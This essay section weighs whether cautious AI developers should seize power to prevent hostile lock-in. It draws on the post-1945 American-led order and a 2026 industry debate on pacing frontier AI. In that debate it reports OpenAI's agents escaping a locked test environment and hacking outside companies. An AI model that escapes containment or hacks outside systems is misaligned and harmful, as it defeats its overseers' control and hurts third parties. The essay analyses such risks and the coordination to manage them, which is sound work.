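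An order can win support despite weak consultation. Germans largely came to support the Basic Law, even though they never voted on it directly and the western Allies had to approve it. Bavaria's parliament rejected it, but accepted that the other states' approval would bind Bavaria too. But Germans could vote out the governments that worked under the Basic Law, and under Article 146 it lapses if the German people freely adopt another constitution. A leading power can also consult others about the rules and then keep special privileges for itself, as the United States partly did after 1945.

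The directors might try to make up for seizing power by holding a worldwide vote on the charter afterwards. They would have unchecked power over the voters, many of whom would vote yes out of fear. Even an honest majority would mean little unless the directors were prepared to lose the vote and had left someone else strong enough to make them accept a loss.

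## What does the American-led order after 1945 show?

In 1945 the United States was by far the strongest country in the world, and many of its leaders believed that a free world would not protect itself. They set up rules and institutions rather than conquering their main rival or withdrawing from world affairs. Because those rules and institutions have lasted for decades, this is the best-documented case of a dominant liberal power building a protective order. The record also covers how the United States treated people who resisted, and what happened when a later US government came to dislike the order.

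### What the United States had and what it built

The historian Paul Kennedy estimates in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) that the United States came out of the war making more than half of the world's manufactured goods and holding almost two-thirds of its gold reserves. It had about 12 million people in uniform. About 400,000 Americans had died, compared with perhaps 27 million Soviet citizens, and American factories were intact. The United States was also the only country with atomic bombs, although it had very few.

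The United States gave up part of its strength almost at once after the war, shrinking its armed forces to about 1.5 million by mid-1947. Meanwhile, it led in creating several institutions, accepting some limits in each and keeping some privileges.

| Institution | What the United States accepted | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations (1945) | A ban on force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval | A permanent seat on the Council and a veto, shared with four other states |
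| International Monetary Fund and World Bank (agreed at Bretton Woods, 1944) | A duty to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price | About a third of the votes, and the world's main reserve currency |
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (1947) | The same tariff cuts for every member | Exceptions, including a 1955 waiver for its farm quotas |
| NATO (1949) | A promise to help defend its allies, and decisions by consensus | An American as supreme commander in Europe, and control of American nuclear weapons |

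Between 1948 and 1952 the Marshall Plan also gave Western European countries about $13 billion, roughly 5% of American output in 1948. The United States asked the recipients to decide together how to use the money. It also offered aid to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, but Stalin refused and made his satellites refuse.

American officials drafted a new constitution for occupied Japan in about a week in February 1946, and the occupation ended in 1952. The Western Allies gave up most of their occupation powers in West Germany in 1955. Both countries became stable democracies and soon competed with American industry. They are the best available examples of a conqueror imposing a political system and then handing power back, though American troops stayed in both.

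### Why would a dominant state tie its own hands?

Ikenberry (2001), in *After Victory*, compared the settlements that followed the great wars of modern history. He argued that the kind of order a winner can build depends on its ability to make commitments and restrain its own power. His explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. A war leaves one state far stronger than the others, who fear that it will either dominate them or abandon them.
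2. The leading state expects its advantage to shrink. It wants arrangements that will still suit it when it is weaker, and it would rather not pay to force everyone to obey in the meantime.
3. It therefore offers a bargain. It accepts limits on how it uses its power, and the weaker states agree to take part in an order that broadly serves its interests.
4. The weaker states need a reason to believe the offer. If the leader is a democracy, they can watch its debates and lobby its politicians, and joint institutions give them a regular say.
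5. Governments, armies and companies then build their plans around the institutions. Leaving becomes more expensive every year, so the order can outlast the leader's peak.

The American-led order after 1945 was an attempt to solve the commitment problem behind preventive war, because a dominant state that ties itself to institutions has more to lose by behaving badly. In a review of *After Victory*, Talbert (2019) calls the result a paradox, since the winners who did best were those who limited their own power.

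Ikenberry finds the first serious use of such binding institutions in 1815, when the powers that had beaten Napoleon agreed to consult one another. But monarchs who decided policy in private could promise little. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson designed a more ambitious system, but the US Senate voted against joining it. The arrangements after 1945 went much further, at least among the industrial democracies.

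Step 2 matters most for a cautious actor. Suppose a leading state that dominates the others gets 65 of every 100 units of joint gains while it is strong, after subtracting the resources it uses for enforcement. Once it has declined and the others resent it, it gets 35. If it instead restrains itself under a bargain, it gets 58 while strong and 50 afterwards. Over the two periods, restraint brings 108 units compared with 100 for domination, so even a selfish state should restrain itself. If the state never declines, however, domination brings 130 and restraint 116.

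The numbers are invented, but the reversal is a real problem for protective preemption. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage does not expect to decline, so the cautious directors would have no selfish reason to strike Ikenberry's bargain and would have to keep to it out of goodness alone.

Randall Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* praised the book as a first step but doubted that institutions such as NATO bind a leading state. That doubt is reasonable, because these bodies got most of their strength from the country they were supposed to restrain. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold without consulting the IMF, and nobody could make him resume. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq after failing to get the Security Council's approval.

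Still, breaking the rules had consequences. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and Turkey stayed in NATO. Allies could also withdraw. In 1966 President de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told American forces to leave the country, and they left. Ten years earlier, Soviet tanks had crushed Hungary's government days after it announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. Breaking the American-led institutions' rules seems to have had consequences that American leaders could accept but usually preferred to avoid.

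### Who sent the invitation?

In a 1986 article, the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called the American position in Western Europe an "empire by invitation". After the war, Western European governments often wanted more American involvement than Washington was offering, and they asked for loans, then a military guarantee, then troops. In 1948 Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, worked hard to draw a hesitant United States into an alliance. The directors' plan differs in an important way, because nobody has asked the directors to rule.

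But the United States helped choose the governments that invited it. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) lists 117 cases between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) deliberately tried, at some cost, to help or hurt one side in another country's election. The United States was responsible for 81 of them. The two powers interfered in about one in nine of the world's competitive national elections during that period. In 64% of cases, voters did not know about the interference before election day.

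The United States intervened in eight Italian elections and five Japanese ones, more than anywhere else, and both countries were central to its order. Its methods ranged from campaign money to drugging a rival candidate before a press conference in the Philippines in 1953. On average, an intervention added about three percentage points to the favoured side's vote. That can decide a close race, but Italy's Christian Democrats beat the left by about 17 points in 1948, so they would probably have won without help. Italian voters did invite American leadership, though Washington had paid for some of the campaigning.

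Officials who took part often said they had intervened because the other side was doing so, an excuse that a cautious actor might find tempting. Levin searched specifically for elections in which the two powers backed opposite sides and found only seven, so the interference these officials claimed to be answering was usually absent. They may sometimes have believed their own excuse, and the Cold War certainly affected whom they regarded as dangerous. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extends the data to 2014 and has 37% more cases, partly because it covers more years and partly because Levin re-examined the old ones.

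### Governments that Washington removed

The United States also tried to replace governments. In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) used declassified archives to count 64 covert and six overt American attempts during the Cold War. Her count includes some of the election campaigns in Levin's data. Twenty-five of the covert attempts put a US-backed government in power. Washington supported authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64 covert attempts and promoted democracy in about one in eight. At least six of the 64 sought to replace a liberal democracy with a dictatorship.

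O'Rourke classes 25 of the covert operations as preventive, meaning that Washington acted out of fear that the countries would join the Soviet side. This is the reasoning of protective preemption on a small scale, and it led a country that sincerely saw itself as freedom's defender to help overthrow elected leaders. Roughly half of the governments these operations brought to power later fell to assassination, coup, revolution or war. In Guatemala, the CIA helped remove the elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, in 1954. An assassin killed his successor three years later, and a civil war that began in 1960 lasted 36 years and killed about 200,000 people.

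A defender of American policy might say that openly rebuilding a country, as in Japan, is a fairer test than secret operations, which bring out the worst in any state. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten ran that test in *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, published in International Security. They report that countries where a foreign power removed the leader in the twentieth century became little more democratic, on average, than similar countries left alone. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

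Monten and Downes (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, studied 70 cases and found that sponsoring elections and building institutions helped only where the country was already fairly rich, had few ethnic or social divisions and had some experience of representative government. Germany and Japan met these conditions unusually well, which explains why democracy-building went well there. Iraq in 2003 did not meet them, and the war there killed about 4,500 American troops and, on conservative estimates, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The country made very little democratic progress in the decade that followed.

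Their choice of cases may make the record look bleaker than it is. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, points out that they count only interventions that forcibly removed a leader. This leaves out El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pushed an ally to liberalise, and the international settlement that ended the war in Bosnia. He also notes that efforts to build democratic institutions had a positive effect in their data, although in the most careful comparisons it was too weak to be sure of. Adding failed attempts would make the record look worse, and he thinks the overall result might well be much the same.

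Downes's *Catastrophic Success* (2023) covers two centuries of cases and finds that imposed regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, but does not make conflict between the intervener and the target country less likely. According to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, more than 40% of the countries where regime change was imposed had a civil war within ten years. The interventions did not cause all of those wars, since stable countries are less often targets.

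The directors could hope to do better, because advanced AI might make every country rich, which would remove one of the obstacles. But it would not give people a shared history or make them alike. A seizure of world power would impose regime change on every country at once, and the combined population would be more divided than any that a ruler has governed before.

### Was it a by-product of the Cold War?

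Some scholars deny that the United States set out to build a liberal order after 1945. In *The Myth of the Liberal Order* (2018), Allison argues that the long peace between the great powers came from a dangerous balance between two nuclear-armed rivals, and that Americans took on commitments abroad mainly to protect their own democracy from Soviet communism. In "Bound to Fail" (2019), John Mearsheimer says the Cold War order was a Western bloc organised to compete with another bloc, and was neither international nor liberal. Washington tried to build a liberal order for the whole world only after the Soviet collapse, and he thinks the attempt was bound to fail because it provoked nationalism and helped China to rise.

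Porter (2018) complains that nostalgia for the order hides the coercion, resistance and unintended consequences that came with it. In *America and the Rules-based order*, he adds that people who talk of "rules" take for granted that the United States should be the supreme enforcer, which leaves Americans unable to understand why anyone would resist. McNally, in *Humble Grand Strategy*, says Porter traces American successes to "dark bargains with illiberal forces". Yet Leigh Bureau's summary of Porter's later book, *The False Promise of Liberal Order*, calls the American version "the gentlest order yet".

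The Cold War can't explain the UN, the IMF and the World Bank, because American planners designed them in 1944 and 1945, when the Soviet Union was an ally, and wanted it to take part. But the Cold War does seem to explain which later projects Congress backed. Congress approved the Marshall Plan in April 1948, weeks after communists had seized control of Czechoslovakia. A proposed International Trade Organization, which had no such emergency behind it, never got through Congress, so governments relied on the narrower tariff agreement instead.

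The evidence from after 1991 is mixed. NATO doubled from 16 members to 32, when it should have declined if it had been only a response to the Soviet Union. This growth is roughly what Ikenberry's theory predicts, although many of the new members joined because they still feared Russia. But the United States also invaded Iraq at a time when no rival could make it hesitate. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After Victory*, revisited his argument in light of that war and China's rise.

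If the critics are even half right, American leaders treated their allies well partly because those allies might otherwise have drifted towards Moscow. An actor who removed every rival would also remove that reason for good behaviour, which is a problem for the directors that the critics did not mean to raise.

### How neutral was it?

The order left its members fairly free to run their own affairs. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found NATO. Communist Yugoslavia belonged to the IMF and later joined the tariff agreement, and Sweden built a large welfare state without trouble from either. Occasionally the United States even enforced the rules against its friends. When Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt in 1956, Washington made them withdraw, partly by blocking Britain's access to IMF money while the pound was falling.

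But like any protective order, the American-led order suited some people much better than others. It worked well for members who wanted open trade and private investment, while governments that needed IMF loans in the 1980s often had to cut spending and sell state companies to get them. In 1974 poorer countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to call for a "new international economic order" with better terms for exporters of raw materials, but rich countries ignored most of what they asked for.

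The ban on conquest protected existing borders, including many that colonial officials had drawn, but it did not free the people already under foreign rule. By the UN's count, about 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in dependent territories when it was founded. With few exceptions, nobody asked them about its charter. Decolonisation later gave most of them their own governments and seats at the UN, but under rules that others had written.

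The founders also made their own privileges very hard to remove. Amending the UN Charter requires the agreement of two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of the five can block any amendment that would remove its veto. The Charter provided for the members to consider a general review after ten years. In 1955 the General Assembly agreed in principle to hold one at a suitable time, but it has never taken place. The Council did grow from 11 seats to 15 in 1965. That is a lot of revision compared with a dictatorship, but very little given how much the world has changed since 1945.

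### When the founder turns against its own order

Since January 2025 the United States under President Trump has attacked or abandoned much of the order it built. On his first day back in office Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. His administration closed the main American foreign aid agency and imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court, which the United States had never joined. In February 2025 it voted with Russia against a General Assembly resolution condemning the invasion of Ukraine. In April it announced tariffs of at least 10% on goods from nearly every country, despite American commitments in earlier trade agreements. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from another 66 international bodies and agreements.

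The same month, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to stand trial. His vice-president took over and most of his government stayed in place. Downes and Monten found that interventions that remove a leader but leave the institutions alone are the least likely to lead to democracy. Two weeks later Trump threatened extra tariffs on eight European allies to make Denmark give up Greenland. He dropped the threat within days and said he would not use force. But the order had appealed to small countries mainly because it kept stronger neighbours from taking their territory.

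Trump's supporters have a case. The terms were set when the allies were in ruins, and for decades many of them spent little on defence because Americans would protect them. Under American pressure, NATO members agreed in June 2025 to raise defence and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. A bargain that nobody may ever reopen would be a kind of lock-in. The trouble also began before 2025. The United States had been blocking appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court since 2017, the court stopped working in 2019, and the Biden administration did not revive it.

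The episode changes how step 5 of Ikenberry's argument looks. He expected the order to hold together because leaving it would become harder. But leaving became harder for the weaker members too. European armies had come to rely on American intelligence, satellites and spare parts, and Canada's industry on American customers, so threats against them worked better in 2025 than they would have in 1950. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that great powers were now using economic integration as a weapon. He admitted that countries like his had long known that the story of a rules-based order was partly false, and had gone along with it because it was useful.

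Ikenberry's explanation also relies on the leading state being an open democracy. The publisher's summary of *After Victory* credits the "open character of the American polity" with making restraint possible. Kaufman (2025) writes that concern about the decline of American democracy has grown substantially since Trump's return to office. If foreigners can no longer count on Congress or the courts to slow a president down, they have less reason to trust American promises, whoever is president.

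Some of those brakes still worked. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used for most of his 2025 tariffs gave him no power to impose them, though he immediately announced new ones under another law. A 2023 law forbids a president to withdraw the country from NATO without the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. Other countries adapted. The European Union, China, Canada and others had already set up their own appeals system for trade disputes, and in January 2026 the EU concluded a large trade agreement with India.

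An order that depends on its founder's restraint also depends on the restraint of every successor. Eighty years is 20 presidential terms. If each term had a 5% chance of bringing in a government hostile to the order, the chance of at least one such government in that time would be 64%. The directors may be right about their own characters, but they would also have to vouch for whoever ran the company, or the AI systems, long after they had gone. This is a reason to set h in the earlier test lower than the directors' honest assessment of themselves would suggest.

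### How far the comparison goes

The United States grew strong mostly through its own economy, entered a war that others had started, and became dominant after the war wrecked the other major powers. The directors would instead seize their position. The American record is therefore evidence about what a protector does with a large lead, but it can't show whether an actor who took power by force, against people who had attacked nobody, would behave as well.

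The United States also never eliminated its main rival. The Soviet Union had its own bomb by 1949, and American presidents had to consider how Moscow would respond to almost everything they did. They also had to answer to voters and keep the allies whose bases they needed. It is hard to say how much of the restraint came from American values and how much from these pressures. But the worst American conduct tended to be in places such as Guatemala, where the local people could do least about it, which suggests that the pressures accounted for much of the restraint.

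Many of the order's members had consented to it, and they could say no. India stayed out of both alliances, and France sent American troops home. Nothing was permanent either. The fixed price of gold ended in 1971 and the Soviet Union in 1991. American enthusiasm for the order also faded, though historians will disagree about when. When the United States turned on its partners in 2025, they still had armies, currencies and other countries to trade with.

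## What can cautious actors do short of taking control?

Suppose two shops on the same street would both like to close on Sundays. If only one closes, it loses customers to the other, but if both close, neither loses much. The selection argument is about actors in the position of the shop that closes alone. A cautious actor can avoid that position by holding back only if its rivals do too, or by competing as hard as anyone while sharing control of what it builds. Either approach might work even if one-sided restraint loses.

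An alternative doesn't have to be very good to be better than seizing power. In the earlier example, a measure with no downsides of its own only had to bring the chance of hostile lock-in below 58%. It is harder to know whether any such measure would work on a founder who wants to win.

### Limits that bind rivals too

To agree on mutual limits, rivals need terms they can measure, a way to check compliance, and a response to violations. AI companies might, for instance, cap the computing power they use for a single training run and let inspectors examine chip records and electricity use in one another's data centres. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal, models would be tested for dangerous abilities, and if one company's model failed, that company and the others would pause. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom at least somewhat agreed that companies should pause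 development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Cheating is hard to deter when the prize is control of the future. Suppose a company that cheats gains G if it gets away with it and loses L if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability q. The company can expect to gain by cheating when (1 − q)G is greater than qL, so q has to be above G/(G + L) to deter it. If the gain is twice the penalty, inspectors need to catch two cheats in three. If the gain is permanent control of the future, worth perhaps 50 times any penalty, they need to catch 98%. The threat of a fine would therefore do little to deter the founder. Inspectors would have to find his project early enough for somebody to stop it.

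Weak inspection could even leave honest companies worse off. Suppose an agreement cuts the chance of hostile lock-in from 60% to 50% if everyone keeps it, but raises it to 70% if a rival cheats unnoticed and gets ahead. If the agreement has a 60% chance of holding, its expected value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, no better than seizure. If inspectors always notice cheating soon enough for the others to catch up, a failed agreement only returns everyone to the original 60%. The expected value is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46.

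Companies may not be free to make such an agreement among themselves. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated, verified pause. The companies would probably need a government to permit or impose the limits.

### Getting ahead together

If some rivals never accept limits, cautious actors could pool their strength and try to stay ahead of them as a group, while each member keeps enough power to stop the others from taking over. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single country doing so. He thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but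 several are unlikely to all do so. Countries that wrote the AI's constitution together would also be less likely to make the AI loyal to one head of state.

MacAskill disagrees with people who want to concentrate power to get through a dangerous period. He doesn't think their view is insane, because fewer powerful actors means fewer who could cause a catastrophe. But he thinks any single actor would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and that people with total power reflect less because they have no equals to challenge them.

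The protection depends heavily on who can physically control the system. Suppose each of five democracies independently has a 20% chance of turning authoritarian. The chance that all five do is about 1 in 3,000, and the chance that at least three do, enough to win a vote, is about 6%. But if all the machines are in one country and its army could seize them, the relevant risk is that country's 20%, regardless of the treaty. Democracies also influence one another, so their failures would not be fully independent.

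A leader who promises to share power therefore has to give others something they can withhold. The cautious company could split the code that unlocks its strongest model into five parts, keep one, give one to each of four governments, and require any three parts to run the model. It would have to do this early, while the governments could still make it comply. They would also have to verify that it hadn't kept a complete copy of the model, which would be difficult because software is easy to copy.

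A coalition is the alternative that holds up best if restraint means losing the race, because its members don't have to slow down. For the same reason, it does little to end the race, and outsiders might see little difference between a coalition and a conqueror. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* focuses on a project that several governments, mostly or entirely democratic, would sponsor and meaningfully oversee. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having planned it, if AI then improved fast enough. Forethought recommends that the governance of such a project be explicitly temporary, and that countries left out receive major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty.

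Those reassurances raise the commitment problem again, so the excluded countries would be safer if they held something the coalition couldn't take back, such as a share of the chips or part of the code. MacAskill set out his more detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), but described it as work in progress that he did not plan to pursue.

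### Promises that run out

A one-month pause is much easier to agree on than a thirty-year one. MacAskill builds on this with *bootstrapping*, a hopeful counterpart to lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use short periods of power to gain longer ones. Suppose the leading country pauses frontier AI development for a month just as AI starts to speed up its own improvement. If its leaders realise during that month that they need longer, they can add another month, and later perhaps several more. Each time, they would know more than they do now and have better AI advice.

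He imagines a constitution developing in the same way. The leading country would invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing rules for a world with human-level AI, including who may use the resources of space and what rights AI systems should have. If a month were too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it.

The leading country can pause AI development and stay ahead as long as the pause is shorter than its lead. If it is six months ahead, it can stop for one month and still be roughly five months ahead, but stopping for six would erase its lead. It can therefore start the pause alone but needs others to join before long. As an incentive, MacAskill proposes in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026) that countries that verifiably pause may send delegates to draft the treaties on AI limits, space and the rights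 of digital minds, while a country that kept racing would give up its say in them.

Jacob Watts, a reader of the original post, objected that a series of longer and longer constitutions could also describe a world sliding into lock-in, first for a month, then for a year. If the first constitution lasts one month and each extension lasts twice as long as the period before it, nine votes to extend would carry the arrangement past 85 years, and the ninth vote alone would settle the rules for almost 43 of them.

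Delegates could reduce this danger by fixing the length of every extension, so that no vote could cancel the next one. They could also require a larger majority each time. But frequent deadlines are risky for a pause on AI. Unlike the end of an emergency government's mandate, which gives people their ordinary freedoms back, the end of a pause restarts the race. Companies could spend the pause buying chips and preparing their next training run, then start it as soon as a vote to extend the pause failed.

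Another reader, OscarD, warned that people who want AI to advance quickly may oppose even a one-month pause if its supporters openly say that it could lead to a much longer one. He didn't suggest hiding the plan. A cautious actor that hid it would be asking people to agree to something other than what it intended.

### The pacing debate of 2026

The AI industry has been debating a practical version of these ideas since the summer. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than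 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives.

The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the shopkeepers' problem. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they didn't yet ask for the slowdown itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, called this the most important open letter in years. He also printed criticism from Nate Soares, who thought the letter played down the danger, and noted that others call any groundwork for an international slowdown deal tyranny. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By one rough count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed it, compared with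 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up because it increasingly helped to build its own successors, and that a more capable swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He thought that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

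1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

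Days earlier, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had made a similar appeal, writing in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's essay (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

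On 30 November, Amodei outlined the legislation he wanted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside each company. The government could block releases, and even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. That last power resembles MacAskill's bootstrapping, although Amodei's plan gives it to an agency rather than to the countries or companies that agreed to stop.

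Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Two analyses suggest that the waits would delay advanced AI by much less than a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The six-week training delay would put off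 dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both analyses use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the November essay, he raised the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

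David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. He argues that small developers, unlike big companies, can't absorb the fixed costs of compliance. This is a fair worry about a broad law, but the plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The waiting period might also hurt the leader most, since it would have the strongest model to leave unused, but it would also make it harder for rivals to overtake the leader quickly.

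**Who decides?** Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was then winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei gave bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors have power only because the government requires them. He adds that modestly paid evaluators working among Anthropic's highly paid engineers might soon apply for jobs there. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, agrees that AI needs regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

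The November plan partly answers Karpf because it would legally require evaluators. It also leaves states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A draft that senators were negotiating in September would have let Washington block unsafe models but overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But much depends on what counts as a "significantly" more capable model, and the companies know more about that than any legislator does. If the companies also write the definition, the public has little protection against one that suits them.

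**Would a 60-day wait help China?** Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the wait delayed them by 126 days and Chinese companies lost no time, a six-month lead would shrink to about two months, and a twelve-month lead to about eight. That would work against the lead of up to two years that Anthropic had asked for in May. The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies rely on copying American models, because the wait would leave them less to copy.

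Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, which the United States can't get from a lead of a few months, so it needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline is a much weaker measure than putting inspectors in data centres.

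### Forcing those who refuse

The pacing plans need enforcement, because if one participant breaks the rules without penalty, the others will soon break them too. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

Within one country, enforcing limits on AI training is ordinary government. A company that ignored an order to stop training would face a court and eventually the police, but it could appeal, and its owners could campaign to change the law. Countries have no shared authority over them. Members of a treaty could refuse to sell chips to a government that rejected the limits, and if that failed, they might sabotage or bomb its data centres. That would be preventive force against a country that had never agreed to their rules and had attacked nobody. So a scheme of mutual limits can itself involve a small protective preemption.

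Enforcing mutual limits would still be very different from a seizure of power by the cautious directors, because the countries that enforce the rule would also obey it, and none of them would get to build the forbidden system. The schoolteacher in Peru, whom the directors would have ruled, would only be barred from training a frontier model, which she couldn't have done anyway. A country under sanctions could get them lifted by admitting inspectors, and it would keep its government and its army. If one member started to abuse the rules, the others could stop cooperating, as France did when it sent American troops home.

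Much of this difference disappears, though, for people outside the coalition. If democracies with a billion people between them enforced limits on the whole world, seven people in eight would have no vote on those limits and couldn't remove the enforcers, however carefully the members had divided power among themselves. Letting any country join on equal terms would help, but a government that relies on censorship to stay in power might never accept the conditions.

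Members can also lose control of their own enforcers. Suppose they ban superintelligence everywhere except in a joint agency that needs it to catch cheats. The agency would be stronger than all of them, and their votes would count only as long as it chose to obey. Something similar could happen more gradually if one country supplied most of the inspectors, chips and missiles. Members could test how far this had gone by asking whether they could still shut the enforcers down the day after a raid. If they couldn't, their own agreement would have let the enforcers seize power.

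The members may also act too slowly. If the founder needs three weeks to finish his system and the members need three months to reach a decision, their rules won't stop him. They could agree beforehand on what evidence would justify a strike and let one member carry it out without another vote, provided it faced an investigation afterwards. But that member would have to judge the evidence alone and under pressure, and could destroy the data centre of a company that was only working on medicine.
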